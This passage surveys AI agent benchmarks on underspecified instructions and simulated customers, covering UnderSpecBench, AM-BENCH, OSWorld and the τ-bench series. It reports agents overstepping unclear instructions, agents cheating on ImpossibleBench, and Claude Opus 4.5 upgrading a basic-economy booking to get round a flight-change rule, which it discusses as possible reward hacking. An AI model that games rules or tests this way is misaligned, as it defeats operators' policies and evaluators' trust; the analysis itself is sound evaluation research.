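DeepSeek-V4 has both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs. It would rank first on a benchmark that reported only successes. If only oversteps were reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 would rank above the other models, but an agent that did nothing would score even better.

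Ji and colleagues report a higher range of violations, from 55.8% to 67.8%, but they count only the runs in which an agent acted. Vague targets reduced safety the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the target was least clear. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread to other people's systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

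How often a model asks also depends on its harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect the model asked more in Codex because Codex offers a more obvious way to ask. Similarly, agents in ImpossibleBench cheated less when they could hand a faulty task to a person.

UnderSpecBench records when an agent asks a question but gives no points for it. Counting questions together with safe successes would give Haiku in Claude Code 65.9% and DeepSeek-V4 38.5%, reversing their order. But this score would also reward questions about instructions that were already clear. Ji and colleagues recommend that training reward agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when the instruction is complete. The benchmark could use the same rule, because its designers know how clearly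 each instruction is worded.

### When nobody answers

Some gaps in instructions prevent an agent from finishing a task, while others let it finish but break a rule it doesn't know about. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these gaps by rewriting 48 tasks from two existing suites, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. Each task has a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, one full task asks the agent to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location. The line count is still the correct result in all of these versions.

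Huang and colleagues tested five models, each in four harnesses, and ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeds if it completes the original task and obeys all the original rules.

Nobody answers the agents' questions, so asking usually leaves the task unfinished. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the full version of the task.

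| Version | Completed the task | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
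| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are probably too high because they are based on the assumptions that each answer supplies all the missing information and that an agent then does as well as if it had started with that information. In Ambig-SWE, agents that received answers still did significantly worse than they did with the full reports.

The score of zero for missing constraints is due more to the benchmark's design than to the agents. In the full version of one scheduling task, the agent may not open protected profiles or validation packets. The altered version drops this rule, removes the warnings from the tools' descriptions and invites the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that does so still fails for breaking the original rule, even though it had no reason to suspect the rule existed or to ask about it.

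The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because they give a careful agent something to question. The scheduling task, for example, keeps a general ban on secret material but describes the same tools as useful for the final submission. Agents completed 72.3% of the tasks with ambiguous constraints but often broke a rule in doing so, so they succeeded on only 33.7%. The estimated benefit from answers was small, which suggests that agents seldom asked first.

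Whether a benchmark gives credit for questions can change which agent scores higher. Averaged over the six altered versions, agents in the Codex harness succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often than agents in the NullClaw harness. But NullClaw's agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with roughly 10% in the other harnesses. When the estimated benefit of the answers is included, NullClaw leads Codex by 6.4 points.

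GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best two of the five models on the full tasks but came fourth and fifth on the altered ones, with or without the estimated answers. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on both complete and incomplete instructions.

### Vague by accident

Many benchmark instructions are unintentionally vague. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and found that many tasks seemed ambiguous at first, though a reasonable guess often matched the expected result. Working out what the instruction meant was sometimes by far the hardest part of the task.

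In one task, the agent has to align the first text box to the right on slide 3, in the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the text box is part of a group, so "the first textbox" might mean the whole group or only the top box. One of the two reviewers considered the instruction fatally ambiguous. The other thought the best guess was to align the text in the top box of each group, which is what the grader checked for.

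There is a good case for keeping such tasks. People often give their assistants vague instructions, and an assistant that asked about every possible reading would be tiresome. Knowledge of the work also helps resolve ambiguity. Reviewers who were more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to find an instruction too ambiguous to follow. On this view, making a sensible guess is part of the skill a computer-use benchmark should measure.

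The argument against this is that the score then combines two abilities, using the software and interpreting the task as its designers did. An agent might know how to align text and move boxes but fail because it chose a different reasonable interpretation. A newer model might also score higher because it shares the designers' assumptions more often, without being any better at using the software.

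Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tasks. If several people who know the software independently agree on what an instruction means, a capable agent should be able to work it out too. If they disagree, the grader accepts one reasonable reading and rejects another. The slide task seems closer to the second kind, although two reviewers are too few to be sure. For such tasks, designers could accept every reasonable result, as XLANG Lab did for the task of joining two tables.

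The number of affected tasks is also unclear. People completed 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld study, and Epoch AI infers that ambiguity affects at most 28%. But 28% is an upper limit only on the tasks those people failed because of ambiguity. They may have guessed correctly on other ambiguous tasks where an agent would guess wrong. Some of their failures also had other causes, such as unfamiliar software.

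Testing agents on a clarified copy of each doubtful task would answer the question more directly. The copy of the slide task would specify the text in the top box of each group. If agents scored much higher on the clarified copies, the difference would measure how much of the original difficulty came from interpreting the instructions.

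## How does a simulated customer work?

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with tasks set in an online shop and an airline. The simulated customer in these tasks has to explain a problem, answer questions, react to refusals and decide when to end the conversation. A simulated user that only supplies a missing detail, as in AppWorld-UL, can work from a short list of answers.

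### One conversation, start to finish

The agent plays a customer-service representative. It has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent never sees.

In one published retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. She makes both requests together. If the shop can do only one of them, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. According to the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and brief.

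Under the shop's policy, Mei has to choose between the return and the exchange. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the suite's successor, reprints a version of the policy in which an agent can return or exchange items only from an order with the status "delivered", and either action changes that status. Mei's three items came in one order, so arranging either the return or the exchange rules out the other.

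A successful conversation would go roughly like this. Mei makes her two requests, and the agent asks for her email address or her name and ZIP code, because the policy requires it to identify her first. It looks up her order and the prices of other pet beds and office chairs. It then explains that it can grant only one of her requests, and that the return would refund $54.04 while the exchange would save her $41.64. She chooses the return. The agent lists the details, waits for her to say yes, which the policy also requires, and processes the return. The model playing Mei then writes a stop marker, which ends the run.

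A program then compares the final database with the reference copy, in which the only change is a single return, and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = database check × output check

An agent that arranges the right return but never mentions the $41.64 therefore scores 0, the same as one that cancels the wrong order.

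Lookups don't change the database, so a wasted or mistaken search doesn't affect the grade unless it leads to a wrong change or a wrong answer. *SABER* (2025) analyzed three models' runs on τ-bench and found the pattern one would expect from this grading rule. Each additional deviation in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the retail tasks. If an agent had a 75% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 1, a 92% cut in the odds would reduce its chance to about 19%.

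τ-bench's designers acknowledged that a reward of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. An agent that returned the bottle without waiting for Mei's agreement would break the policy and still leave the right database behind. So would one that was rude to her throughout.

### Why the instruction has to settle everything

The grader has only one reference database, so each task can have only one correct ending. If Mei had no preference between the return and the exchange, either would be good service, but the grader would fail one of them. Her wish to save the most money determines which one the agent should choose, and her request for the cheapest versions determines which bed and chair it should consider. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, so if a customer has both, the instruction must also specify which one she wants.

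Some instructions are long chains of conditions. Barres and colleagues give the example of Ivan Hernandez, who asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel one item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Otherwise he wants to leave the order alone. Ivan doesn't know whether the order has shipped or what the shop allows, so the agent has to work through the conditions with him.

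Few real customers decide before they get in touch how they would respond to every possible obstacle, and some would accept a compromise they had not thought of. If a simulated customer accepted such a compromise, the result might be reasonable but still fail, because the grader is a program rather than a model that judges the result.

The instruction specifies what the customer wants but not the exact words to use. In τ²-bench, the model playing the customer also has general guidelines. It should write one message at a time, paraphrase the instruction rather than recite it, treat anything the instruction doesn't contain as unknown, and wait for the agent to ask before giving specific information. Giving that information earlier is called premature disclosure, and it can make a task easier because the agent no longer has to think of the question. Besides the stop marker, the customer has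 one marker for being transferred to another representative and another for a conversation that has moved beyond what the scenario covers.

### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, the chance of success in all of *k* runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

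pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark then averages the result over all tasks.

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 6/8, or 0.75. Its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54, because both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21, and its pass^8 is zero because two of the eight runs failed. Squaring 0.75 would give a slightly higher pass^2 of 0.56, but this shortcut overestimates reliability on average, while counting pairs of different runs does not.

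Programming benchmarks often report a similar-looking figure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The same agent has a pass@2 of 27/28, or about 0.96. Pass@k is useful when someone can test several programs and keep one that works, but a customer can't choose a better attempt after the agent has wrongly cancelled their flight.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how consistently they pass each task. Suppose one agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, while another passes each task in four of eight runs. Both have a pass^1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass^4 of 0.5 and the second has a pass^4 of 1/70, or 0.014. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 was below 25%.

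Not all of that inconsistency belongs to the agent, because the customer's wording and mistakes also vary from run to run.

### When the right answer is no

The airline tasks include many requests that the policy forbids. For example, an agent may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, though it may change those on other tickets. The booking tool doesn't check the ticket type, so the agent has to apply the rule itself.

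When a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to fly two days later, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. A customer may cancel only if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. Here too, the tool would accept a cancellation that meets none of these conditions.

The policy also requires the agent to deny forbidden requests, but to transfer the customer to a human representative if a request is beyond the scope of its actions. For example, the agent should transfer a traveller who asks to cancel after flying part of the journey.

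A label that marks a request as forbidden has the same weakness as one that marks a task as infeasible. It is wrong if some permitted sequence of actions gets the customer what they want. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) gives an example. A customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy booking, and the benchmark counted only a refusal as correct. But the policy lets every customer change cabin, including those in basic economy, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the booking and then changed the flights, which the policy allows outside basic economy. The grader marked the run as a failure.

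Anthropic called the solution legitimate, and the text of the policy mostly supports that. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but the model had already upgraded the ticket when it changed them, and the customer would pay the higher fare. However, the policy allows a cabin change "without changing the flights", and an airline might have meant that to rule out doing both. Anthropic also has an interest in how its own model's work looks, though it concedes that in other settings a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking (exploiting the wording of a rule in an unintended way).

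An airline could settle whether the solution was legitimate by adding a sentence to its policy. The grader had no way to determine this from a database that didn't match the reference. If the solution was legitimate, an agent can behave well without earning a reward of 1. To repair such a task, the designers could forbid the two steps in the policy, give the customer a reason to refuse the extra cost, or accept both outcomes.

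### Wrong answer keys

The Opus case is unusual only in being ingenious. A team at Princeton University found errors in nearly half of the airline tasks. Its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or specification, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds:

- Some answer keys are simply incorrect, with the wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong type.
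- Some contradict the policy. They expect the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, or to issue a compensation certificate when the customer doesn't meet the conditions.
- Some task descriptions are ambiguous or leave out something the agent needs.
- Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, so no agent can do what the customer asks.

The answer keys that contradict the policy do the most harm because they reward agents for breaking the rules. Tasks with dates in the past are unintentionally impossible, as were the OSWorld tasks whose websites had changed.

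Faults on this scale make the old scores hard to interpret. An agent that passed all 26 sound tasks and failed the other 24 would score 52%. The best score on the Princeton team's leaderboard for the full set, *TAU-bench Airline*, is 56%, shared by o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best of 13 agents scored 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks, but with so few tasks, each is worth almost four percentage points. The Princeton team also removed one type of agent from the leaderboard in December 2025 because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test.

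Barres and colleagues had already reviewed the airline and retail tasks for τ²-bench. They ran a simulated conversation for each task and looked for missing details, excessive detail and more than one valid solution, but many errors remained. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 announcement of the third version, credits later corrections to an Amazon audit called τ²-Bench Verified and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. Sierra's *τ-Bench*, the home page of the code, reports more than 75 fixes. The airline, retail and telecom sets have 279 tasks in total, so that is about one fix for every four tasks.

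The old tasks are still available, but according to Future AGI's *Tau-Bench Explained*, the original 2024 code now carries a warning that its tasks "are not updated". Two scores labelled τ-bench may therefore have been graded against different answer keys.

### A customer with a phone

In τ-bench, simulated customers can only talk. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added telecom tasks in which the customer also has to operate a simulated phone, because the agent can't fix problems such as a missing signal remotely. The customer has 30 tools, half for checking things on the phone and half for changing them. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records.

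In one task, John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The agent finds his account and asks him to check the connection. The model playing John calls a tool, which returns the phone's actual state, and reports that airplane mode is on. The agent asks him to turn it off. He does, but there is still no signal. The agent then has him check the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognise, and asks him to take it out and put it back in. The status bar shows full signal, John thanks the agent, and the run ends.

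A program tracks the phone's state, so the simulated customer doesn't have to make up what happens when he presses a button. The guidelines also forbid him to invent results, use a tool before the agent asks, or carry out several actions at once. The last two rules prevent a capable model playing the customer from fixing the phone by itself, in which case the agent's ability would go untested.

The agent's actions can affect the customer's side, and vice versa. If a customer has no service because of an unpaid bill, the agent sends a payment request and the customer pays. The agent then lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone. The agent must still refuse some requests. For example, it may not lift the suspension if the line's contract has expired, even if the customer has paid everything.

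Barres and colleagues also found a way to avoid writing each answer key by hand. They built the tasks from small problems, each with three parts:

1. One set of commands creates the problem, such as switching airplane mode on.
2. A second set solves it, using tools that the agent or customer has.
3. A third checks the result, for example that the phone is connected.

The problems fall into 15 groups, and a task includes at most one from each group so that its problems don't clash. A program then runs each combination to confirm that the checks pass once all the solutions have been applied, and not before. This produced 2,285 tasks. The benchmark uses 114 of them, chosen to balance the type of complaint and the number of problems, which ranges from two to nine. Because the checks fail at the start, an agent can't pass these repair tasks by doing nothing.

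The telecom grader checks only these final conditions instead of comparing entire databases. It therefore accepts different ways of getting the phone to work, which would have helped in a case like Opus 4.5's. But it would also pass an agent that had the customer change an unrelated setting, as long as the phone worked at the end.

Some of the simulated telecom customers have a persona. The easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and comfortable with ordinary phone settings. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms, shares information only when asked and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos. A third group of tasks has no persona. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, but they did about as badly without a persona as with the librarian, or worse.

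That last result is puzzling, and it is hard to explain because each task had only one persona, assigned at random. The three groups therefore contain different tasks, about 38 each if the split was even, and some of the difference may come from the tasks. Running every task with every persona would separate the effect of the persona from that of the task.

### What it costs to work through a customer

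Barres and colleagues removed the simulated customer to test how much of the difficulty came from it. They gave the agent a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it. They also gave it all the tools, including those for the phone, so it could turn off airplane mode itself.

With a customer, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks on a single run and o4-mini passed 42%. Working alone, they scored 18 and 25 percentage points higher, or about 52% and 67%. Both could evidently solve many problems that they couldn't talk someone else through.

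However, the comparison changes several things at once. The agent working alone gets a clear summary, reads the phone's state directly, and has no customer insisting on one action at a time. The other agent has to draw the facts out of the customer and rely on the customer's description of the phone. The customer can also make mistakes, although Barres and colleagues found errors that ruined the task in only 3 of 50 telecom conversations, too few to explain the whole gap. The differences of 18 and 25 points are best understood as the combined effect of working through this particular simulated customer, rather than as a measure of how badly the models communicate.

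The tasks themselves were also difficult. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, both models' success with a customer fell close to zero. They also did worse on long tasks when working alone, and the advantage of working alone shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. In a third condition, the agents still dealt with a customer but received the correct sequence of actions in advance. Both improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so they had also had trouble working out the solution.

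Simulating the customer is also a large part of the cost of running the benchmark. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, each task cost about 8.6 cents for the agent and 5.9 cents for the customer, or roughly $40 for one run of all 279 tasks.

### The τ benchmarks in late 2026

The telecom tasks no longer distinguish between leading models. Two models score 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, which is equivalent to failing one of the 114 tasks. In mid-2025, the best of the four models that Barres and colleagues tested passed about half. Scores on the airline tasks are lower. Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* on October 22, 2026, with 80.2%. Given the history of those answer keys, some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault.

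The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 18, 2026 and adds harder material. In its banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents instead of in a single policy document. These documents also describe tools that aren't in the agent's initial list. To handle a disputed payment, for instance, the agent might have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The simulated customer has tools, as in telecom, according to the documentation of a test suite from UK Government BEIS. The agent sometimes has to find a tool in the documents and give it to the customer.

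At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, the figure rose only to 40%, so finding the documents was not the main difficulty. As of December 1, 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%).

The other addition replaces typed messages with speech. The simulated customer may have an accent and call from a noisy café over a poor connection. Every two seconds, a separate language-model component decides whether the customer should interrupt, give way or make a small sound of acknowledgement. Researchers can also adjust how patient the customer is. A common failure occurs at the start of the call, when the agent mishears a name or email address and can't identify the customer.

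Voice agents have still improved quickly. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best one scored 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. On the same tasks, text models that reason before answering score about 85%, and GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't, scores 54%.

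## How often does the simulated user go wrong, and what reduces it?

A simulated user can break its instructions in several ways:

- It may give information before the agent has asked for it, which is premature disclosure. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, quote a telecom customer that opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."
- It may drift from its goal. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, describe a simulated user that was supposed to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. When Monday failed, it asked for Friday.
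- It may give in too easily. In an airline example from Barres and colleagues, the customer had instructions to ask for a human representative if the outbound flight was unavailable. The agent offered to look for other flights instead, and the customer agreed.
- It may end the conversation too early. A retail customer confirmed a change to an order and wrote the stop marker in the same message, so the run ended before the agent could make the change.
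- It may claim an action it did not take. Another of Jain and Sandhu's customers wrote "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now" but never used the tool, and the phone stayed in airplane mode.

Simulated users also invent facts and leave out conditions. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search databases of health records, repeats a conversation when the simulated user makes a serious mistake. Of the errors that led to repeats, 41.8% were omitted conditions, 19.5% were conversations ended early and 15.6% were actions outside the simulated user's instructions.

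Some of these errors hurt the agent and others help it. An agent can lose a point it was about to earn if the simulated customer ends the conversation early, and it may gain one if the customer gives in. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ benchmarks to Southeast Asian languages, labels serious errors that helped the agent separately from those that hindered it. However, its charts combine the two, so readers can't tell whether the errors raised or lowered the scores.

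### The τ²-bench audit

In 2025, Barres and colleagues checked the simulated customers in τ²-bench by hand. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each conversation and compared every customer message with the general guidelines, the task's instructions and any tool results. They called an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign otherwise.

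| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| Critical errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |
| *Types of error:* | | | |
| Broke a rule of the conversation | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Left out a condition | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a fact | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Ended too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The original table lists three critical errors in telecom, though its caption mistakenly gives the number as zero. The main text puts the rate at 6%, and an appendix includes one of the conversations. In it, the customer accepted an offer to speak to a human technician and immediately wrote the marker for a completed transfer, which ended the run before the agent could make the transfer.

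All eight telecom errors were of this kind, and they were critical only when the task required a transfer. Ignoring the marker until the agent had used its transfer tool might have prevented all of them.

Barres and colleagues credit the low telecom error rate to the simulated phone, whose tools and tracked state leave the model less to remember or make up. This is plausible. The fall from 20 errors to 8 in samples of 50 is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between six critical errors and three could easily be. But the telecom tasks also differ in other ways. A program assembled them from small problems, while the retail instructions often contain chains of conditions.

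The definition of a critical error also misses cases where the customer gives away the solution. This doesn't prevent the agent from completing the task, so it counts as a benign error. The audit has no separate category for premature disclosure, although the customer's guidelines forbid it. The annotators may have counted some cases as broken rules of conversation.

### One agent, seven customers

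*UserProxyBench*, released in September 2026, measures how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's score. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. Seven models each played the user once in each of the 375 tasks from the telecom, airline, retail and banking sets.

They also graded the simulated customers. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's private instructions, such as not revealing a phone number before the agent asks for it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Opus then graded each conversation without being told which model had played the customer. A customer's fidelity is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion.

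| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward | Customer's fidelity | Cost of the customer per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 | 5.6¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 | 18.4¢ |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 | 2.5¢ |
| Gemma 31B | .737 | .845 | 1.8¢ |
| Gemma 26B | .720 | .759 | 1.5¢ |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .720 | .752 | 0.6¢ |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .644 | .599 | 1.4¢ |

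The same agent's mean reward ranged from .644 to .796 across the seven simulated customers, a difference of 15.2 percentage points. The range was wider on the retail tasks, from .588 to .886. With one run per task, differences of a few points could be chance, but 15 points is too large for that. About half of the range is due to GPT-5.4 mini, as the agent's reward varied by 7.6 points among the other six customers.

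Agents on a leaderboard often differ by less than that. On the banking tasks, for instance, the three leading models in December 2026 were within a percentage point of each other. Scores for two agents are therefore hard to compare unless the same model simulated the customer for both.

As the simulated customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about ten times as much as Gemma 31B but followed its instructions less often. Sonnet ran without extended reasoning because of a limitation in the test software, so this result may understate what it can do.

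### Why the task score can't expose a bad customer

Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rate in conversations with and without each type of error. They made the comparison separately for each customer model and set of tasks, then averaged the differences.

Goal deviation, which includes abandoning the goal, stopping too early and accepting a forbidden outcome, occurred 134 times. In those cases, the pass rate was an average of 51.5 percentage points lower. The errors may not have caused the whole difference, because simulated customers may make them more often in long, difficult conversations that the agent would have failed anyway.

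Premature disclosure was much more common, with 480 cases, but it lowered the pass rate by only 4.3 points on average. The pass rate fell in some comparisons and rose in others, and the median difference was a gain of 3.3 points.

The reason is that the grader checks only the final state. If a simulated customer gives its phone number too early, the agent can still find the right account and fix the right problem, so the final state is the same as if the agent had asked. In successful conversations where the customer disclosed too much, the agent on average made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. It earned the same reward for doing less of the work that the task was supposed to test.

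Overall, the simulated customer broke at least one criterion in 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed. On telecom, GPT-5.5 scored .947 whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the customer, but Sonnet met all its criteria in 47.4% of those conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 73.7%.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a simulated customer's mistakes ruin five runs out of 100 and rescue five others, the agent's average is the same as it would have been with a perfect customer, even though ten results are wrong. A low average is also ambiguous, since it can come from a weak agent or from a customer that keeps ending the conversation early. Someone has to check the customer separately to detect either problem.

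Some disclosures help the agent more than others. Almost any agent would ask for John Smith's phone number, so a customer that volunteers it helps only a little. A customer that reveals which compromise it would accept helps far more, but the fidelity score counts both as failures. When Jain and Sandhu left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. The best simulated customer therefore depends on which errors would distort the test most.

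Telecom had the lowest fidelity of the four sets, averaging about .55 across the seven customers, compared with .78 to .82 for the others. Telecom was the most reliable set in the 2025 audit, but that audit had no category for premature disclosure, so the two results may not conflict. A simulated phone lets the customer check for a signal instead of guessing, but the model playing the customer can still disclose information too early, or skip the tool and make up the result. In one conversation, Gemma 26B reported that a picture message had gone through when the last check had shown a failure.

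The fidelity scores have weaknesses. The same model wrote and applied the criteria, and only one person checked a sample of its work. Jain and Sandhu also used a program to search the telecom records for runs in which the customer never performed a phone action that the solution required. They found 54 such runs out of 658, and Opus had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them. In some of these the agent may never have asked for the action, in which case the customer was not at fault.

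### Four bad replies in 312

The simulated user in AppWorld-UL appears much more reliable. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies and judged whether a person with the same information would have answered similarly. Four replies (1.3%) failed this test.

They also tried three models as the user, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. The agent passed 39.2% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. This 5.3-point range is about a third of the range in *UserProxyBench* and may be partly due to chance.

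The two benchmarks differ most in what the simulated user does. In AppWorld-UL, the user only answers the agent's questions, using its short list. It can't open the conversation with its phone number or end the run early, and it has no phone to operate, so most of the errors in *UserProxyBench* are impossible or unlikely there.

The two checks also count errors differently. AppWorld-UL's error rate is per reply, while a customer in *UserProxyBench* fails if it breaks any criterion in the whole conversation. If 1.3% of replies were wrong and errors were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one error. Chen and colleagues' standard was also more lenient, since a reply could break a strict disclosure rule and still pass as one a person might give.

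The choice of models matters too. Chen and colleagues tried three large OpenAI models, while *UserProxyBench* included several small ones. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the range in *UserProxyBench* is only 7.6 points, not far from 5.3.

A simulated user this restricted would be less useful for testing how an agent handles a customer who objects to a refusal or brings up a second problem.

### Giving the customer an agenda

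An ordinary simulated customer has to keep track of its goals, determine which conditions apply and write a natural message, all in one step. Several fixes split up these tasks.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditional rules that guide the simulated customer in τ³-bench's banking tasks. In one task, the customer has lost a wallet, and if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The model playing the customer improvises only what no rule covers. Customers in *UserProxyBench* were more consistent on banking than on the other task sets, with fidelity between .753 and .885, but banking differs from those sets in many ways besides its rules.

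*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the customer's goals outside the conversation, in an ordered list called an agenda. A language model first splits the written instructions into facts, tasks and conditions. In one example, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size one with clicky keys and a backlight. He will accept one without a backlight only if the agent reports that nothing matches all his requirements.

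In each turn, the model first updates the agenda using a few fixed commands, which add a task, remove a finished one, change one because a condition now applies, or leave the agenda unchanged. It then uses the updated agenda to write the customer's message. Yusuf's compromise stays inactive until the agent reports that no keyboard matches.

Zheng and colleagues tested six models as the simulated customer, with Qwen3-235B as the agent. They also used Qwen3-235B to rate each customer on 12 criteria, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. On the retail tasks, the average score rose from 67 with τ²-bench's ordinary simulator to 84 with ARGUS. The share of conversations in which the customer leaked information or accepted something its instructions ruled out fell from 44.8% to 21.7%. The share that ended early fell only from 8.4% to 6.4%.

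They also measured "illusory success", the share of the agent's successes in which the simulated customer had broken at least one criterion. It was 33.6% for ARGUS and between 48.1% and 60.6% for the five other methods they tested. In one case, the customer was supposed to ask for an expensive hotel and choose the cheapest only if several remained. It skipped the request and took the cheaper of two hotels. Both happened to be expensive, so the booking was correct, but the agent never had to handle the preference for an expensive hotel.

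"Illusory" is too strong a word for some of these successes, because one criterion requires the simulated customer to end with the exact stop marker, and a misspelled marker can't have helped the agent choose the right product. Failures on this criterion fell from 11.8% to 1.8% on the retail tasks, so part of the improvement is better formatting. Even with ARGUS, a third of the successes involved a simulated customer that had broken a rule.

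The agent's score is a poor guide to the quality of the simulated customer. With ARGUS, the customers followed their instructions better on both the retail and airline tasks, but the agent's average success rate rose only on the retail tasks, from 46% to 58%. On the airline tasks, it fell from 42% to 40%.

Some of ARGUS's benefit comes from its clearer instructions. Zheng and colleagues gave the ordinary simulator the same organised goals and rules as ARGUS, but no agenda to update. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the retail customer, the score rose from 65.1 to 78.0, compared with 85.6 for ARGUS. With Gemma 3 27B on the airline tasks, the score fell from 72.2 to 69.9, while ARGUS reached 80.9.

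Asking the model to check its own messages was much less effective. When the model approved or rejected each message before sending it, the average retail score was 69, barely above the ordinary simulator's 67. When it criticised and rewrote rejected messages, the score was 65. A likely reason, according to *From Conversation to Query Execution*, is that correcting one error often introduced another because the model couldn't satisfy every rule at once.

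These comparisons rely on a model's judgement, but five of the researchers also labelled 90 conversations and mostly agreed with the model. Agreement was weakest on whether the customer had applied a condition correctly, which was also where the researchers disagreed most with each other. ARGUS is slower and more expensive. With the largest Qwen model as the customer, a conversation cost about 1.2 cents instead of 0.24 cents. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small model to use the agenda, and it scored 85.8 on the retail tasks for about a tenth of a cent.

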